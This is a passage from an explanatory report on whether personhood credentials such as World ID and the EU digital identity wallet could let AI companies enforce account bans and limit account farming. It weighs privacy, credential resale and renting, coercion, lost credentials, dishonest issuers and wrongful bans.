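| First account at company A | Old | 18 |
| Second account at company A | New | 18 |
| Account at company B | New | 16 |

Company A finds 18 on its list of banned codes and refuses the second account. It has never learned the person's name.

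Comparing codes is also much more accurate than looking for similar devices or faces. The detector in the earlier example produced almost a million false flags, but two honest people would practically never share a code. The issuer can still make mistakes when it checks whether somebody has enrolled before, but the AI company doesn't add more.

The ban works only if the company requires a credential for every account. If the credential is optional, or people can use the model without an account, a banned user can keep using the model without a credential. A thief who takes over an active session can also skip the check, and a reseller could enrol with one credential and pass on requests from thousands of customers.

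### What the company can't do

If the returning user has described plans for an attack, company A can tell the police that somebody it banned is back. It can hand over the conversations, email address and network address, but it can't get a name from the credential. The issuer can't supply one either, because it can't tell which of its members produced the code. A credential might have blocked the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account or prompted OpenAI to review it, but it would not have helped officers find her.

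The credential doesn't hide the other traces people leave, such as card payments. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still track users through their browsers.

Company B can't tell that the person it knows as 16 is the one company A banned. If the companies agreed to use the same number in the calculation, each person would have the same code at every company. A ban at one company could then apply at all of them, but so could a mistaken ban. The companies could also combine their records of what the person had asked.

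*Human Continuity for HTTP* (Brézun, 2026), a proposed web standard, avoids this by describing a shared way for websites to request stable codes, each tied to one website and one purpose. Brézun works for Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. The proposal is an early draft and leaves the cryptography to later documents.

Brézun also advises websites not to request a stable code when a less revealing method would do. A company giving away $5 of free credit could accept an anonymous, single-use token because, unlike when enforcing a ban, it would not need to recognise the person later.

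### How many accounts one person could open

A choice of issuers gives people more than one credential, and a company may also let each credential open several accounts:

**accounts per person = issuers accepted × accounts allowed per credential**

Adler and colleagues suggest that a website could allow, for example, three accounts per credential without being able to link them, which would protect people who separate their accounts for privacy. If the website accepted credentials from three issuers, each person could open nine accounts, and a user banned from one could still have eight.

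A limit of nine accounts per person would still be a serious obstacle to account farming. The labs that used 24,000 accounts to copy Claude would have needed about 2,700 people, each enrolled with three issuers. But the limit would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who needed only two accounts.

A company can reduce the number of spare accounts by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with each other whether somebody has already used it. This reduces the choice that multiple issuers were meant to provide.

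### Selling, renting and coercion

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantee of one credential per person holds only if people can't resell or share credentials. Brézun accepts that abuse won't disappear, and expects attackers to switch from creating accounts to seeking access to other verified people.

There is some evidence that people have already sold such credentials. In 2023, the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that people in China were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30, according to Gizmodo. World ID, then called Worldcoin, replied that the sellers were passing on verified IDs, not iris scans. Biometric Update reported that the project had detected several hundred cases of fraud, and noted that BlockBeats had not established whether the scans were genuine or had worked. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT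 Exposes Project* reports that the crypto investigator ZachXBT more recently argued that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project.

At $30 per credential, farming a $100 credit would be unprofitable in the earlier example, where a farmer could pay at most $17.50 for a false identity. But a buyer can use the same credential at several companies, and unlinkable codes prevent the companies from noticing. If three companies each offer $100, the credential costs $10 per account and farming is profitable again.

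Renting could be cheaper, since the holder only has to pass one check and hand over the account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can open unlimited accounts. If a credential can open only one account at each company, a holder who rents that account out can't open another there, either to rent or to use. That would deter someone who relies on ChatGPT for work, but not someone who doesn't plan to use it.

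Repeated checks make a bought credential less useful. World ID's product for Zoom video calls compares a live selfie with the face image from enrolment and with the call video. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that each check stays valid for 24 hours by default, though employers can extend this to 30 days. If an AI company required a similar daily selfie, it would hinder people who buy credentials and burden honest users, as the repeated ID checks discussed earlier would.

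A selfie shows that the holder is present but doesn't show whether they are willing. An abusive husband could make his wife enrol and then use her credential himself. If the company banned the credential because of his actions, she would lose access and might be unable to explain what happened without putting herself in danger.

### Lost credentials and dishonest issuers

People lose their phones, so issuers need a way to replace credentials. If the replacement has a new secret, it also produces a new code. In the small example above, changing the secret from 12 to 9 changes company A's code from 18 to 11, so the banned user looks like a new customer.

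Expiry dates can cause the same problem. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly to limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. But if every renewal creates a new secret, a ban lasts only until the next renewal.

Under Brézun's proposal, a person who loses their phone would get the same codes back, because the codes depend on the verified person rather than on a secret stored in one device. This would make bans last, but it also means that some part of the system must be able to reproduce a person's codes. Brézun acknowledges that long-lasting codes increase the risk to privacy.

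Easy replacement does have the advantage of making credentials riskier to buy. A seller could take the buyer's money, report the credential lost and get a new one, which would cancel the one they sold. Buyers would pay less if they expected this.

A dishonest issuer is harder to deal with, because it can create credentials for people who don't exist. The AI company would see thousands of valid proofs, and the privacy protections would keep it from checking who was behind them. A government that issued credentials could supply its own propaganda workers this way. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. An auditor could notice if a country had issued more credentials than it has residents, but a few thousand extra would be easy to hide. If the AI company stopped accepting the issuer's credentials, honest holders would lose access too.

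An issuer can also abuse its power by denying people credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could withhold them from dissidents. If AI companies required a credential, those dissidents would lose access without having broken any of the companies' rules.

### When the ban is a mistake

If a company banned somebody by mistake, a stable code would stop them from opening another account, possibly for life, as a ban tied to a passport would. In a footnote, Adler and colleagues mention this risk and recommend making rules easy to find and understand. That would help people who break a rule by accident, but not people the company wrongly accuses.

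The two earlier guesses about Anthropic's mistakes imply that about 51,000 or 800,000 wrongful bans from the first half of 2026 were never reversed. If each banned account belonged to a different person and a stable code had enforced the bans, that many people would have been shut out.

Companies could limit the harm by letting most bans expire, perhaps after a year, and reserving permanent bans for serious violations. They could also hear appeals without asking for a name, because the banned person can prove a code is theirs by producing it again. Having several issuers gives innocent people another way back in, though guilty people can use it as well.

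### The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU is developing a phone app that will store digital versions of documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Using it will be optional.

Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Liang (2026) reported in *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* that Romania launched one around the start of September. A Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification rules.

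The wallet can prove who somebody is or confirm a fact about them, such as a qualification, but neither proves that they are unique without naming them. Showing a full identity card reveals the name, and thousands of people can prove that they hold the same kind of degree. A government could add a personhood credential to a wallet, since it has already checked the holder's identity. Adler and colleagues recommend building on existing digital documents in this way.

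Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track and doubt that its privacy safeguards are ready, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). A personhood credential would need stronger protection than an ordinary digital ID, because it is meant to keep even its issuer from tracking the holder.

### World ID

World ID comes closer to the 2024 proposal. To enrol, a person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their face and irises. As the company describes it in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the iris images into a code, checks that the person has not enrolled before, sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. The system still has to keep something derived from earlier scans, or it couldn't recognise someone trying to enrol twice.

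About 6 million people had signed up for World ID by July 2024. In October 2026, its app was available in more than 150 countries, but the company's "Proof of Human" still required a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Someone who lives far from an Orb can download the app but can't get that proof.

Version 4.0 of World ID lets people recover their accounts and use several devices. It produces a one-time code for each verification, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Changing codes make people harder to track, but a company can't use them alone to recognize a banned user who returns. For that, it would need a stable code like the one Brézun describes.

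Regulators in several countries have objected to how World ID collects biometric data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the data it had collected there, because it had used its own cryptocurrency to persuade people to consent. The Philippine privacy authority raised a similar objection in October 2025 and ordered a halt, and the company said it would appeal, according to Biometric Update. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some countries had lifted earlier restrictions.

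Paying people to enrol may also have encouraged them to sell their credentials. Someone who visits an Orb for the money and has no use for the credential has little reason not to sell it.

### Whether AI companies accept these credentials

No major AI provider appears to accept World ID or the EU wallet for opening an account. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) listed World ID's partners, including Zoom, Tinder, Okta and Shopify, but none that develops a leading AI model. It also reported that the project had struggled to attract everyday users. World ID launched products for banks in October but did not name a bank as a customer.

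The checks that AI companies already use make little allowance for digital credentials. Anthropic's check and OpenAI's check on organisations have required physical documents, so a European with a government-approved digital wallet would still have to photograph an identity card.

OpenAI would face a conflict of interest if it adopted World ID, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. Two of the 2024 proposal's three lead authors also worked at OpenAI, although the paper says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system. Accepting credentials from several unrelated issuers would reduce the conflict and give users a choice.

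An AI company could start by offering a personhood credential to people who would otherwise have to show a passport. In the earlier example of 10,000 flagged accounts, 200 honest customers lost access because they refused to show ID. Some of them might agree to prove that they are unique if they didn't have to give their names. An account farmer would still need a different person for almost every account.
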